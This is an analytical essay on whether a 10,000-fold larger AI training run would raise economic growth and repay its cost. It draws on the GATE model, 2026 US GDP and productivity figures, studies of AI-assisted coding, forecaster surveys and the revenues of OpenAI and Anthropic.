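In the first three rows, AI starts to take over more tasks at 1e27 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2026. In the last row it starts at 1e31, so the 10,000× run has no effect. Jaime Sevilla roughly estimated about 1e31 for full cognitive automation, but no experiment has established either threshold.

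GATE also models investment. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and divides the chips between training and running AI, so as to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Training a larger model uses chips that could be running digital workers, but it lets AI automate more tasks. It also means that the hardest tasks AI can already do take less computing to run, because a smaller model needs more computing to do them.

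*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50% to 70%. These results surprised Epoch's own researchers. They then assumed that displaced workers never find other tasks, that investors doubt AI will get past 30% of tasks, and that AI developers keep only part of the benefit from their research. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

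Weak links hold growth back so little in GATE because workers displaced by AI can move to the tasks it can't do. The model's default σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is about 0.6. With unlimited AI on 30% of tasks and the displaced workers doing the rest, the economy would have about 2.5 times as much effective labour. If output rises with the 0.6th power of labour, a typical assumption, it would increase by about 70%. That is growth of 20% a year if the increase takes three years, but less than 4% a year if it takes fifteen.

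GATE's high growth therefore comes largely from how fast it automates tasks. Its default simulation starts in 2025 and has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, so AI must take over about 30% of tasks within a few years. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the number of tasks people do initially falls by only 1.7% a year, or 4% in the fast case. Even if σ were 0.3 in GATE, automating the first 30% of tasks would raise output by more than a third. The choice of σ matters more later, when only a few tasks are left to automate.

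Potlogea and Ho call the 23% extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that announced the model, also advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions.

The planner's investment is even less realistic. GATE puts the best level of AI spending in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of world output, because the world's wage bill is so large that automating work even slightly sooner is worth a great deal. But this calculation treats it as certain that enough compute will automate everything, and it counts benefits to the whole of society. When the model includes investor doubts and the lost research benefits, spending falls only to about 15% of world output.

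Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap could equally be evidence against GATE, because investors may have noticed something the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of physical work or the share of the benefits that customers would keep.

### Work that needs a body

GATE treats a digital worker as a perfect substitute for a person on every automated task, including physical ones such as plumbing. But a training run produces only software, so automating those tasks also requires building robots.

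Whether growth becomes explosive depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 leaves out robots, and they mention that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, their formula would require the economy to save 83% of its output for growth to become explosive. That percentage is a starting point rather than a prediction, because robots that worked around the clock would each replace several people, and mass production should make them cheaper. Still, the argument for explosive growth has to account for the cost of robots as well as computing.

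Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the better reasons to doubt explosive growth, but they still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth. The largest plausible FLOP gap they found in earlier work was ten orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown by perhaps 17.5× a year, which would cross that gap in eight years. It would take about 16 years if spending on chips stopped growing and all further gains came from better chips and algorithms. They also point out that automating the last tasks adds the most value, because it removes the final bottlenecks limiting the rest of production.

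This reply assumes that robots lack only compute. They also need records of physical work, which hardly exist on the internet, and factories to build them. If machines never take over some essential jobs, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In their example, people keep 5% of tasks permanently. With σ at 0.3, automating the other 95% makes the economy 3.6 times as large before growth slows, if nobody moves to the remaining work.

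### Rules and scarce inputs

Governments could slow growth by limiting large training runs or by reserving certain jobs for people. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that limits on AI itself would hold for decades, because every country would have a strong reason to break them. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods at home. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

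Rules about who may do a job are easier to maintain, since a country can require human judges or doctors without other countries' agreement. Their effect on output again depends on σ. Suppose people must still do 25% of tasks, because the law requires it or because AI isn't fully reliable and needs supervision. If σ is one-third, output can rise only eightfold, even if displaced workers move into those tasks. If that rise took 20 years, growth would average 11% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. With a σ of 0.5, the limit would be 16-fold, or 15% a year.

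Limits on land and energy would eventually end explosive economic growth, but they would not prevent it from starting. About 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If the built-up area had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold before all the habitable land was used, which would take 16 years at 30% a year.

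Construction time is a more immediate problem. At 30% growth, the economy has to double its equipment every 2.6 years, but a new chip factory takes four to five years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth in their model only slightly, as long as investment continues. In practice, builders would have to start factories for an economy several times larger than the current one. China's economy grew about 15% in its fastest single years, the highest rate any large economy has reached. Explosive growth would have to be twice as fast, though AI would help with the building.

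### From compute to tasks

The least tested assumption in the case for explosive growth is that more training compute automates more tasks at a steady rate. Investors in GATE can doubt this, but in every version of the model enough compute eventually automates all tasks, so it can represent automation that is delayed but not automation that stops partway. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues acknowledge that GATE leaves out training data and treats all algorithmic progress as if it were extra compute. They also cite work suggesting that moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 1e28 and 1e31 FLOP, a range that includes the 10,000× run.

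AI has so far improved faster on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgement. If that continues, a model from a larger training run could automate nearly all of the first kind but little of the second. The tasks left to people would then limit the gain in output, because the automated tasks would depend on them.

GATE also leaves out some things that would increase growth. It holds all productivity outside AI constant, which excludes any discoveries its digital workers might make, such as a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Jones and Tonetti include such discoveries and still get slow growth in their cautious simulation, because they expect automation to continue at its historical pace. Whether a 10,000× run would exceed that pace depends on how many more paid tasks it enabled AI to do.

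## What AI has added to output so far, and what forecasters expect

AI adds to measured output in two ways. Companies build data centres, and the work done within a country counts towards its gross domestic product (GDP) straight away. People also use AI to produce more in their jobs, which is the effect that economic models of automation try to predict. US figures for late 2026 show a good deal of the first effect, but the second is hard to find in them, even though programmers who use AI write far more code than before.

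### What data centres add to growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau raised its first estimate of 3.4% mainly because investment and consumer spending proved higher. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the stronger business investment to software and the AI build-out.

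One fast quarter doesn't show that growth has sped up, because quarterly rates vary a lot. They are given as annual rates, meaning how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) gives 4.4% for the third quarter of 2025, almost no growth for the fourth, and 2.5% and 2.2% for the first two quarters of 2026. Over those four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.3%, which is ordinary for the United States.

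The headline also overstates the building boom's importance. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add a new server to investment and then subtract it if it was imported. Much of the hardware is imported, since Asian factories make most of the processors and memory, and factories in Asia and Mexico assemble many of the servers. Niu Zhanlin (2026), of the Chinese newswire Cailianshe, reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 16.1% in the third quarter and equipment investment at 21.8%. Business investment is about 14% of US GDP, so it contributed roughly 2.2 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. Rising imports took away about 2.6 points. Many of those imports had nothing to do with AI, but the data centres' net contribution must have been well below what the investment figures suggest.

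Another problem with the statistics makes US growth look lower than it is. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the official figures miss most of the income Nvidia generates at home. It estimates that they have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, almost as much as the economy normally grows in a year.

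Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI. This spending adds directly to growth only while it rises from year to year, so if it stayed at 1.4% of GDP, its direct contribution would shrink to almost nothing. A cluster for a 10,000× run, at $200 billion to $350 billion spread over three years, would cost only 0.2% to 0.4% of US GDP a year, so any large effect on output would have to come from how people used the model.

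### Output per hour and the labour market

If people are producing more with AI, output per hour of work should rise faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that nonfarm business output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the estimate to 2.4% on 8 December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020.

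| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but the faster growth dates from a business cycle that began three years before ChatGPT came out. Growth in the latest year was only slightly above the average since 1947. Some of the growth may come from giving each worker more equipment, which raises output per hour even if the equipment is no better than before.

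These data can't test the low forecasts. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's contribution comes to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and the bureau's revision from 2.1% to 2.4% was several times larger. The data do rule out an economy-wide gain of several points a year so far. Output per hour at non-financial corporations rose 5.0% over the year, which would be remarkable if it lasted, but in manufacturing it fell by 0.1%.

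There is little sign of mass displacement of workers either. HRD America reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000. But workers' share of business output was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest in BLS records, which began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year, much less than output per hour.

A falling labour share could mean that machines are taking over tasks and their owners are keeping the savings. It could also mean that a few companies are earning exceptional profits from selling chips and cloud services to everyone else, so it can't show by itself that automation is under way. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, though, one in five said AI now did work that they had once handed to a coworker or contractor.

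### A company that doubled its code changes

Programming is where a productivity effect should appear first, because programmers took up AI early and software projects keep records of almost all the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

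The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase happened to everyone at about the same time, so it could reflect AI, pressure to meet the target or something else in the company.

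Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because nobody assigned the tools at random. Two stricter comparisons, which used only developers who had not yet adopted AI as controls, put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, but neither estimate is statistically conclusive. The researchers think these comparisons understate an effect that grows with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing, though unusually productive people may have used AI more.

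People may game a public target, so the study looked for signs of that. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. This is fairly good evidence that developers did more work, but it doesn't show how much the extra code was worth to the company's customers.

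The company also had almost ideal conditions, with no limit on developers' AI spending. By April 2026 the average developer was using $856 worth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a month, up from $42 the previous July. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, which is not clearly different from zero. Most large companies depend on a lot of old code.

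Anthropic released three much-praised models during the study, but developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after any of the releases. The test was weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last release. It also couldn't detect a benefit that reached both groups at once, such as better automated review. Still, the result suggests that learning to use the tools mattered at least as much as getting a better model.

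### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common. They followed the work through each stage from writing code to releasing it. These were the effects once developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

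| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

So a 180% rise in commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code does very little to make up for a shortage of people to check it. If human effort stays the same, their estimates imply

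g′ = (0.75·g^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where g is the increase in what arrives from the previous stage and g′ is the increase in what this stage produces. If g becomes infinite, the first term disappears and g′ is about 1.59. An unlimited supply of code would therefore increase the next stage's output by only 59%.

Five stages separate writing code from releasing it, and each one shrinks the gain further. Autocomplete raised the amount of code about 3.3-fold, which by this formula should produce 9% more releases, close to the measured increase of 10%. Under the formula, even infinitely fast code-writing would raise releases by less than 10%, so autocomplete had already provided nearly all the benefit available from writing code faster.

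Agents exceeded this limit because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing whole pull requests. That fits Narayanan's argument that a larger model can't speed up software projects much by writing code alone. But Demirer and colleagues' account of the stages is highly simplified, and they fitted it only to the autocomplete results.

### Weak links, a lag or poor measurement

Both studies contain good evidence of weak links. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as much to do. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo their changes more often. If quality really held up, a weak link that seemed to depend on people in 2025 was largely automated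 within a year. But reviewers may have approved code that will cause trouble later.

A lag could also explain part of the pattern. The company took ten months to reach its target, and people are still learning to use agents. New software also takes time to find users. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than those of earlier months had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

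Counting releases is not a very good way to measure output. A team that publishes an update every month will still publish twelve a year if AI doubles what goes into each one. Going by the figures above, each release now contains about twice as many commits, and some of that must be useful. The app-store data leave out improvements to older apps, where most people would notice better software, and the study doesn't cover programs that companies write for their own use. GDP has a related problem because it values a service mainly by what customers pay. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so AI could become much more useful without a matching rise in spending.

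Weak links are probably the main reason so much extra code has produced so few extra releases. The gains shrink at almost every stage, and reviewers were visibly overloaded. Another reason national output has hardly moved is that software makes up only about 2% of US GDP. Even if every software producer raised output by 30% at no extra cost, GDP would rise by about 0.6%. Spread over the four years since autocomplete arrived, that is 0.15 percentage points a year, too little to see in the official figures. AI will have to do much more outside programming before anyone can expect a clear effect on GDP.

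### What economists and AI experts forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026, reports the most useful recent survey. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), it covered 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. They made their forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026, looking 5 and 25 years ahead.

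The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters usually assume less, at 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term, but the economy already often grows at least as fast as 2.5%. People who work on AI gave the same median as economists, even though the public argument between the two professions is mostly about how far apart their views are.

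The survey also described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can run research laboratories with some human help. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress.

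Respondents were then asked to assume rapid AI progress. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes their forecasts for 2050 under that assumption, including economic growth of 3.5% a year and 55% of adults in the labour force. The paper's abstract gives a growth rate of around 4%. Either rate would be excellent for a rich country, and an extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy 28% larger after 25 years than it would otherwise be. But both rates are far below the 30% a year that some models produce, even though respondents were imagining machines that outperform people at much of their work.

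The survey suggests that much of the disagreement about growth isn't about how capable AI will become. Many experts seem to think that the weak links and slow adoption economists describe will limit growth even if AI is very capable. They may be right, though people also tend to stay close to familiar numbers when they forecast something unprecedented. The survey closed in February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and the faster progress reported later that year, so the economists might now give the rapid scenario more than 14%.

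### Epoch's forecasts and the role of compute

Jaime Sevilla gave much higher forecasts on Epoch AI's 2025 podcast. By the end of the decade, with training runs at about 1e29 FLOP and AI companies earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, Sevilla expects growth to rise from around 2% to perhaps 4%. A $300 billion increase in AI companies' revenue in one year would be a little under 1% of US GDP, or about half of that speed-up. The rest would have to come from building data centres or from savings that customers keep. Yafah Edelman thinks that by the end of the decade, spending on infrastructure might show up in GDP more clearly than the use of AI.

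Sevilla and Edelman expect AI to be able to do all cognitive work around 2035. Sevilla thinks growth could then be 10% a year for a few years. Sevilla's rule of thumb is that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth, so raising growth from 2% to 10% would mean automating 8% of tasks every year. Only about 30% of US work can be done remotely, so those tasks would run out in less than four years. This is why Sevilla thinks faster growth needs robots. Edelman is less sure, because AI might make robots much cheaper to design and build, but is confident that automating every job would give growth of at least 30% a year.

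*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add 0.12 percentage points a year to GDP growth, which is higher than his figure for productivity because companies would also invest more. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that widespread adoption will raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, and a scenario with AGI in which growth climbs to 18% a year.

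| Forecast | Growth | What it assumes about AI | Does it need compute to keep growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.12 points extra a year | Modest savings on a few tasks | No |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.68 points extra a year | Widespread adoption | No |
| Survey median | 2.5% a year | Whatever each respondent expects | Not directly |
| Survey, rapid progress | 3.5% to 4% a year | Better than people at many tasks by 2030 | Not directly |
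| Sevilla, 2030 | About 4% a year | A training run of about 1e29 FLOP | Yes |
| Sevilla, 2035 | About 10% a year | All cognitive tasks automated | Yes |

The survey covered what AI would be able to do, not how developers would get there, so its rapid scenario could come about through better algorithms and reinforcement learning, without a 10,000× run. Sevilla's forecasts start from the compute trend, and Sevilla was openly undecided about what follows 2030, when progress might slow drastically or speed up as AI's output pays for more AI. If a shortage of money or chips delayed the largest runs by several years, the 4% and the 10% would probably come late too, while Acemoglu's estimate would hardly change.

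US hours worked grew by only 0.2% over the past year. If that continues, output per hour would have to rise by about 3.8% for the economy to grow by 4% in 2030, compared with 2.4% now. The survey's median forecast would require a rise of about 2.3%, the US average since 2019.

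## Whether revenue could repay the cost

However much a 10,000× run adds to economic output, the people who built the cluster will recover their money only if customers pay enough for the model before a rival offers an equally good one for less.

### The yearly cost of a $300 billion cluster

Take a cluster costing $300 billion, towards the top of the range estimated earlier. Suppose the owner writes it off evenly over five years, owes investors 10% a year on the purchase price, and pays 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for an average draw of a little over 5 GW. Each year the cluster must then earn

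$60 billion (write-off) + $30 billion (return) + $4 billion (electricity) = $94 billion

This figure is slightly too high, because it includes a 10% charge on the full price even after the owner has paid some of it back. Level payments, like those on a mortgage, would lower the total to $83 billion. But the higher figure is safer, because a cluster earns nothing during construction and old chips earn less than new ones.

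A three-month run uses the cluster for a quarter of the year and costs about $23 billion. By the slower of the earlier estimates, a run of 2e29 operations on a cluster at this price would take almost four and a half months and cost about $34 billion.

The cost of a run depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they are written off over three years instead of five, the write-off rises to $100 billion a year, the total annual cost to $134 billion, and the cost of a three-month run to $33.5 billion. Most chips will still work after three years, but Nvidia brings out a new generation every year, and customers won't pay much for an old chip if a new one does the same work for less.

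Goldman Sachs has made a similar calculation for the big cloud companies, described by Zhao Ying (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It finds that if a gigawatt costs $42 billion, a company needs about $11.6 billion of revenue a year from each gigawatt to earn a 15% return. At that price, a $300 billion cluster would have about 7 GW and need $83 billion of revenue a year. This is lower than the $94 billion, despite the higher return, because Goldman writes off buildings over 15 years and applies the 15% to only half of the original spending.

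Morgan Stanley assumes that companies renting out chips take in $22.9 billion a year per gigawatt, according to the same article. At that rate the cluster would bring in about $164 billion a year, nearly twice the revenue required, without any giant training run. Those prices may not last until 2030, when cloud companies will have far more chips to rent out.

### How much the model has to sell

The model's sales have to pay for more than its training run. They also have to cover the chips that serve customers, the researchers, and all the experiments that led nowhere. The required revenue is

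R = K / (m·L)

R is revenue per year and K is the cost of developing the model. The gross margin, m, is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers. L is the number of years the model earns at this rate before something better replaces it.

In the table, L is one year and the run costs $23 billion. Denain and Wu found that final runs took between a tenth and a little under a quarter of research computing budgets at three companies, so the run's share of that budget is set at a fifth in the second row and a tenth in the third. Both rows also include $10 billion for research staff, which is a guess for 2030. OpenAI gave employees $6 billion in shares in 2025, and the company making this run would be much larger than OpenAI was then.

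| What sales must cover | Development cost | Revenue at a 30% margin | At 45% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run alone | $23 billion | $77 billion | $51 billion | $33 billion |
| All research, with the run a fifth of research compute | $125 billion | $417 billion | $278 billion | $179 billion |
| All research, with the run a tenth of research compute | $240 billion | $800 billion | $533 billion | $343 billion |

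*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's margin was about 30% in late 2025. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Ordinary software companies have margins of 70% or more.

The company in the middle case, which would need $278 billion in annual revenue, is plausible. It would spend $153 billion a year on serving customers and $115 billion on research computing, which together equal the yearly cost of almost three $300 billion clusters. The 10,000× run would occupy about a third of the company's chips for three months, close to the share that OpenAI seems to have given GPT-4.5. If chips lasted only three years, the required revenue would rise to about $390 billion.

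The first row applies to a company that already has the chips and is deciding how large to make its next model. It will pay for most of the staff and experiments either way, so the run has to bring in about $51 billion more than the company would have earned without it. Investors deciding whether to finance the whole company need the larger totals.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

No developer earns that much yet. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). In the third quarter it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). So it spent about $2.10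 for every dollar it earned. In 2025 it spent $2.60 per dollar, based on the revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one leaves some costs out.

Anthropic has grown much faster. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. It was $81 billion as of October 31, according to a company filing reported by EconoTimes (2026). That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026).

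Part of the gap between the two companies comes from how they count revenue. Anthropic's figure includes the full value of sales through partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI's $50 billion does not. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI in September had been adjusted to include the full value of such sales, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was $71 billion.

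Anthropic is also closer to covering its costs. Citing the prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. The company's official result was an $80 billion loss, but nearly all of that came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Revenue per dollar of computing is more informative, and it rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

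Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue reached $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. That was 45% more than in the second quarter, when revenue was about two and a half times the first quarter's. Dina reports an adjusted profit, while a headline linked from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an operating loss of $567 million. The difference is probably share-based pay and similar items, which the adjusted figure leaves out.

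To reach $278 billion by the middle of 2030, Anthropic would have to grow by about 40% a year and OpenAI by about 60%. In the $533 billion case, they would have to grow by about 67% and 94% a year, respectively. Both companies grew much faster than any of these rates over the past year, though growth usually slows as companies get bigger. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

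Investors have already bet on revenue of this size. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion was justified only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 at gross margins of 40% to 50%. A fair valuation would be 70% to 81% lower if margins were below 35%.

Anthropic has also promised to spend on this scale. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of that is due by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than the yearly cost of a $300 billion cluster. To keep earning $2.08 for every dollar it spends on computing, Anthropic would need revenue averaging about $225 billion a year through 2030. The prospectus had listed $630 billion of these contracts in October, and Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel contracts worth 70% of that amount.

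### Epoch's $20 billion marker

Epoch AI thought a new model earning over $20 billion in its first year was one sign that might persuade investors. OpenAI's revenue in the twelve months after it released GPT-5 was roughly $24 billion, estimated by interpolating between its reported figures.

That total covers everything OpenAI sold, and GPT-5 was its leading model for only four of those months. Anthropic passed the mark more clearly, with $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it also relied on several models in succession. The industry has shown that customers will spend this much on AI, but not that one expensive model can keep earning for a year, which the calculation above assumes.

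### What the cloud companies need

Developers rent most of their computing, so cloud companies also have to recover the cost. Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2026 that the five largest in the United States would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending. Their AI revenue was still below that level but rising quickly, according to *AI giants' spending set to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

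Breaking even seems to mean earning no return. Goldman's other study, which Zhao describes, covers the $1.73 trillion that six companies are spending in 2026 and 2027. The companies would need $920 billion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, or a little over $300 billion a year, just to cover depreciation and running costs. To earn a 15% return, they would need $1.42 trillion, or about $470 billion a year.

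These figures assume that computing equipment lasts five years. If it lasted three, depreciation would rise from $276 billion to about $440 billion a year. Running costs of about $34 billion would bring the total to roughly $470 billion, so the revenue needed for a 15% return under the five-year assumption would only just cover costs.

Goldman finds the cloud companies' order backlogs reassuring. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $1.69 trillion of orders in mid-2026, and they need revenue equal to only 59% of that to earn a 15% return. But much of the backlog comes from a few AI developers, who can pay only while investors keep funding them. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Amazon records AI revenue even if the money came from Anthropic's shareholders. Repaying the cost ultimately depends on how much the users of AI spend.

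Goldman thinks users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for cloud companies to earn strong returns and application makers to have high margins. The world is spending about $1.5 trillion on software in 2026.

A rule of thumb from the investor David Cahn gives a similar result. It calls for $4 of revenue for every dollar spent on Nvidia's data-centre equipment, according to Axios' *AI's problem* (2024). Roger Montgomery explains that Cahn doubles the price of the chips to cover buildings and running costs, then doubles again so that the companies selling AI can make a 50% gross margin. About $200 billion of a $300 billion cluster would go on computing hardware, so users would have to spend $800 billion over the cluster's life, or $160 billion a year for five years. OpenAI's revenue was running at $3.4 billion a year when Cahn made the estimate and has since grown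 about 15-fold, so even a huge gap can close quickly, although spending on chips has grown enormously too.

### GPT-5's four months in front

Sevilla and colleagues made the most careful public attempt to work out whether a model repays its cost. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much revenue came from GPT-5 alone, so they counted revenue from all of the company's products from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it in December.

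| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $4 billion |
| Staff who were not doing research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

The gross profit was about $2 billion, but other running costs used up nearly all of it. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. Even $2 billion would have repaid less than half of the research spending.

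GPT-5 might have recovered the $5 billion if it had remained the leading model for longer. That would have taken ten months at the same rate of gross profit, or about eight if revenue kept tripling every year, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

The $278 billion in the earlier table for a 10,000× run assumes that the model earns revenue for a full year. If it earned revenue for only eight months, the annual rate would have to be $417 billion. With GPT-5's four months, the rate would have to be $834 billion, more than half of what the world now spends on software each year.

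Four months is probably too pessimistic. Customers don't all leave on the day a better model appears, and developers can sell an old model more cheaply or use it to train a smaller one. The charge for research is also rather arbitrary. Some of that $5 billion must have helped with GPT-6, while some work on earlier reasoning models helped with GPT-5 and isn't in the total.

OpenAI's margin was low partly because it chose to offer ChatGPT free. In 2025 it spent about $4.5 billion on computing for paying users and around $4 billion on free users. Its margin on paying users alone was about 66%. Sevilla and colleagues think advertising to free users could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year, so the higher margins in the table are possible.

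### Cheaper models and lower prices

A developer that spends $23 billion on a run can't stop others from offering something nearly as good. Through distillation, rivals can train on the leading model's answers and get part of its ability without paying for the original run. Some then publish their own models' parameters, so any cloud company can run those models and compete on price.

The price gaps between models are already wide. According to the discussion under *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published parameters, after a temporary discount to $0.87, and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives a larger gap for input tokens. A million cost $0.10 from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B and $3 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the two models match only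 on selected benchmarks.

Falling prices over time reduce a developer's revenue as much as competition does. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, ability worth $25 per million tokens today would sell for about $2 next year, so a developer has to earn most of its money before the price drops.

The leading companies also undercut each other. Long Yue (2026), also of Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices in June 2026 and that Uber had used up a year's AI budget in one quarter. The Uber story can support either side, because its employees clearly wanted the product, but a company that has overspent will look for a cheaper supplier.

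Customers may also resist higher prices because few can yet show what they gain. According to Long, 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity when presenting their first-quarter results, but only 11% quantified the gain in a particular use and 2% the effect on profits. Yet Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that customers' total spending has to keep rising for investors to get their money back, even as the cost per token falls.

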